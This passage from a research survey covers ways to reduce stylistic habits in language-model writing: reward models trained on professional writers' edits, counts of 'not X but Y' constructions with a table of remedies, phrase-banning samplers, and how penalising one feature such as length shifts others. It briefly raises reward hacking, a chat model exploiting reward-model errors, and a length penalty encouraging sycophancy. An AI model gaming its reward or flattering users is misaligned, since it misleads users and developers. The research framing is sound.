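These corrections start from a reward model trained on ordinary raters' preferences. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) instead trained reward models on the judgment of professional writers. Their dataset, LAMP, pairs 1,282 paragraphs written by language models with versions edited by professionals, and scores the quality of both versions from 1 to 10. Because editing leaves much of a paragraph unchanged, the preference for the edited version points to specific changes. Writers can also repair a poor paragraph instead of having to choose between two poor answers, as raters sometimes must.

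The researchers tested the result on 4,729 judgments of writing quality from five datasets. Their best reward model matched 74 per cent of them, while leading language models used as judges did little better than chance. In one example, a model rated its own restaurant scene above one by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature.

A model then revised drafts in several ways, and the reward model chose the best revision. Nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent when the scores differed by more than one point. This is moderate success from a small amount of expensive data. In every training pair, the preferred version was the one a human had worked on, so the reward model may partly have learned to recognise machine text. The writers' test is somewhat reassuring, because the reward model was ranking model-written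 text. But choosing among a few revisions is only weak optimisation, and a chat model trained hard on this reward might still learn to exploit its errors.

### Reducing one habit in a finished model

Other remedies target a single habit. Epanorthosis is the classical term for correcting what one has just said, and chat models are known for one form of it, as in "This isn't a bakery. It's a love letter to bread." In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted such constructions in texts by three Claude models and by people. The models used them more often than people did in English speeches (33.5 versus 14.9 per 10,000 words) but less often in informal answers to questions (1.3 versus 8.2). Boggia acknowledges that neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of genres tested, but they are a reason to aim for a suitable rate in each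 genre instead of zero.

Boggia tried several remedies in Italian. The table gives uses per 10,000 words. The tests used different prompts and models, so the starting rates vary.

| Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| Choosing the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |
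| DPO on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers | 75.4 | 1.7 |

DPO taught the model to rank the training pairs correctly, but the model then used the figure of speech slightly more than before. Training it to imitate plain answers worked far better, though this used more examples and filtered them better. The fine-tuning was stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that an operator can turn up or down. At three quarters of full strength, essays had 12.3 uses per 10,000 words, close to the human rate of about 12. The rate in speeches had already dropped to zero at half strength. In advertising copy, the rate rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at a quarter of full strength before it fell.

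The human rates are doubtful because Boggia's detector produces many false positives. In a check against hand-labelled Italian text, 82 per cent of the cases it found in model text were real, compared with only 17 per cent in human text, where most were ordinary uses of "but". If these percentages apply to the speeches, the human rate of about 14 contains only two or three real cases and Claude's rate of 39.6 contains about 32. The true gap would then be much larger than the measured one, and a model adjusted to the measured human rate would still overuse the figure of speech.

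A program can also ban phrases while the model writes. *Antislop* (2025) describes a sampler that goes back and tries again whenever a banned pattern appears. It suppressed every listed pattern without lowering quality on the project's measures, but it slowed writing by 69 per cent with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96 per cent with 8,000, which makes a text take 25 times as long. The project therefore also offers fine-tuning that makes the listed patterns less likely and changes the rest of the model as little as possible. Prompts can help with variety too, such as by asking for five answers and their probabilities.

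### The substitution problem

Boggia's instruction listed several forms of the figure, and the detector counted much the same forms, so a model could score zero on this test and still write "less a bakery than a love letter to bread". Boggia expects the same problem with bans on individual words, which a model can easily get around by paraphrasing.

Suppose a model ends an advertisement with "not X but Y" 60 per cent of the time, with "less X than Y" 10 per cent of the time and with a plain sentence 30 per cent of the time. If a program rejects every "not X but Y" ending and draws again, the other two keep the same ratio to each other, so "less X than Y" rises from 10 to 25 per cent and plain sentences rise to 75 per cent. Contrasts fall overall from 70 to 25 per cent of endings, but counting only the banned phrase would miss the ones that remain. Mozo Quesada and colleagues saw the same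 thing with names, when models that could no longer use the familiar ones began to use certain others often.

Lamparth and colleagues describe a similar problem with rewards. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a strong reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every token, and compared three penalty sizes with four training runs each. With the largest penalty, the average answer was 170 tokens long, compared with 204 without a penalty, as intended. But the model's stated confidence was higher, at 0.84 instead of 0.80, and its accuracy on open trivia questions was lower, at 41 per cent instead of 56. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their earlier levels.

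The exact solution from the section on optimisation shows how a penalty on one feature can change another. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and it hedges in 60 per cent of the long ones and 20 per cent of the short ones, or 40 per cent overall. A penalty that reduces long answers to a tenth of the total also reduces hedging to 24 per cent, even though hedging isn't penalised. If the model hedged equally often in long and short answers, the penalty wouldn't change how often it hedges. This substitution depends on how the features are correlated in the model's writing.

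Such links can be hard to guess. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, though it had no clear effect on it in their training experiment.

Ordinary tests of reward models can miss all this because they use a fixed collection of answers, while training leads the chat model to write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a collection can always distinguish a successful correction from one that only replaces one bias with another, even if the score includes the true quality of every answer. Their proof uses four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test results, and differ only in the starting chat model. The correction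 succeeds completely in one case, succeeds but strengthens another bias in the second, only exchanges biases in the third, and makes the answers worse in the fourth.

A better test is to train a model briefly with the corrected reward, or use the reward to choose among the model's answers, and then measure several features of the result. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness, and using at least two different starting models. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough to rule out substitution. This test still covers only the features that developers choose to measure.

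### When length and order carry content

All these methods depend on developers being able to tell style from content, but sometimes style is part of the content. Changing the order of "Turn off the power, then remove the cover" changes the advice. A proof may need its extra page, and "take one tablet, not two" needs its contrast. Lamparth and colleagues accept that features such as length partly indicate quality, so removing all of their influence can make a reward less accurate.

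This objection is strongest against methods that aim for no correlation with length, such as ODIN and post-hoc calibration. ODIN lost accuracy in Bu and colleagues' test. The objection is weaker against methods that use pairs with the same content at two lengths, since a longer answer can still win in other pairs by containing more. But someone has to decide what counts as the same content. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters strongly preferred structured answers, and a reward model with no preference between a list and a paragraph would choose differently from them on about half of the pairs.
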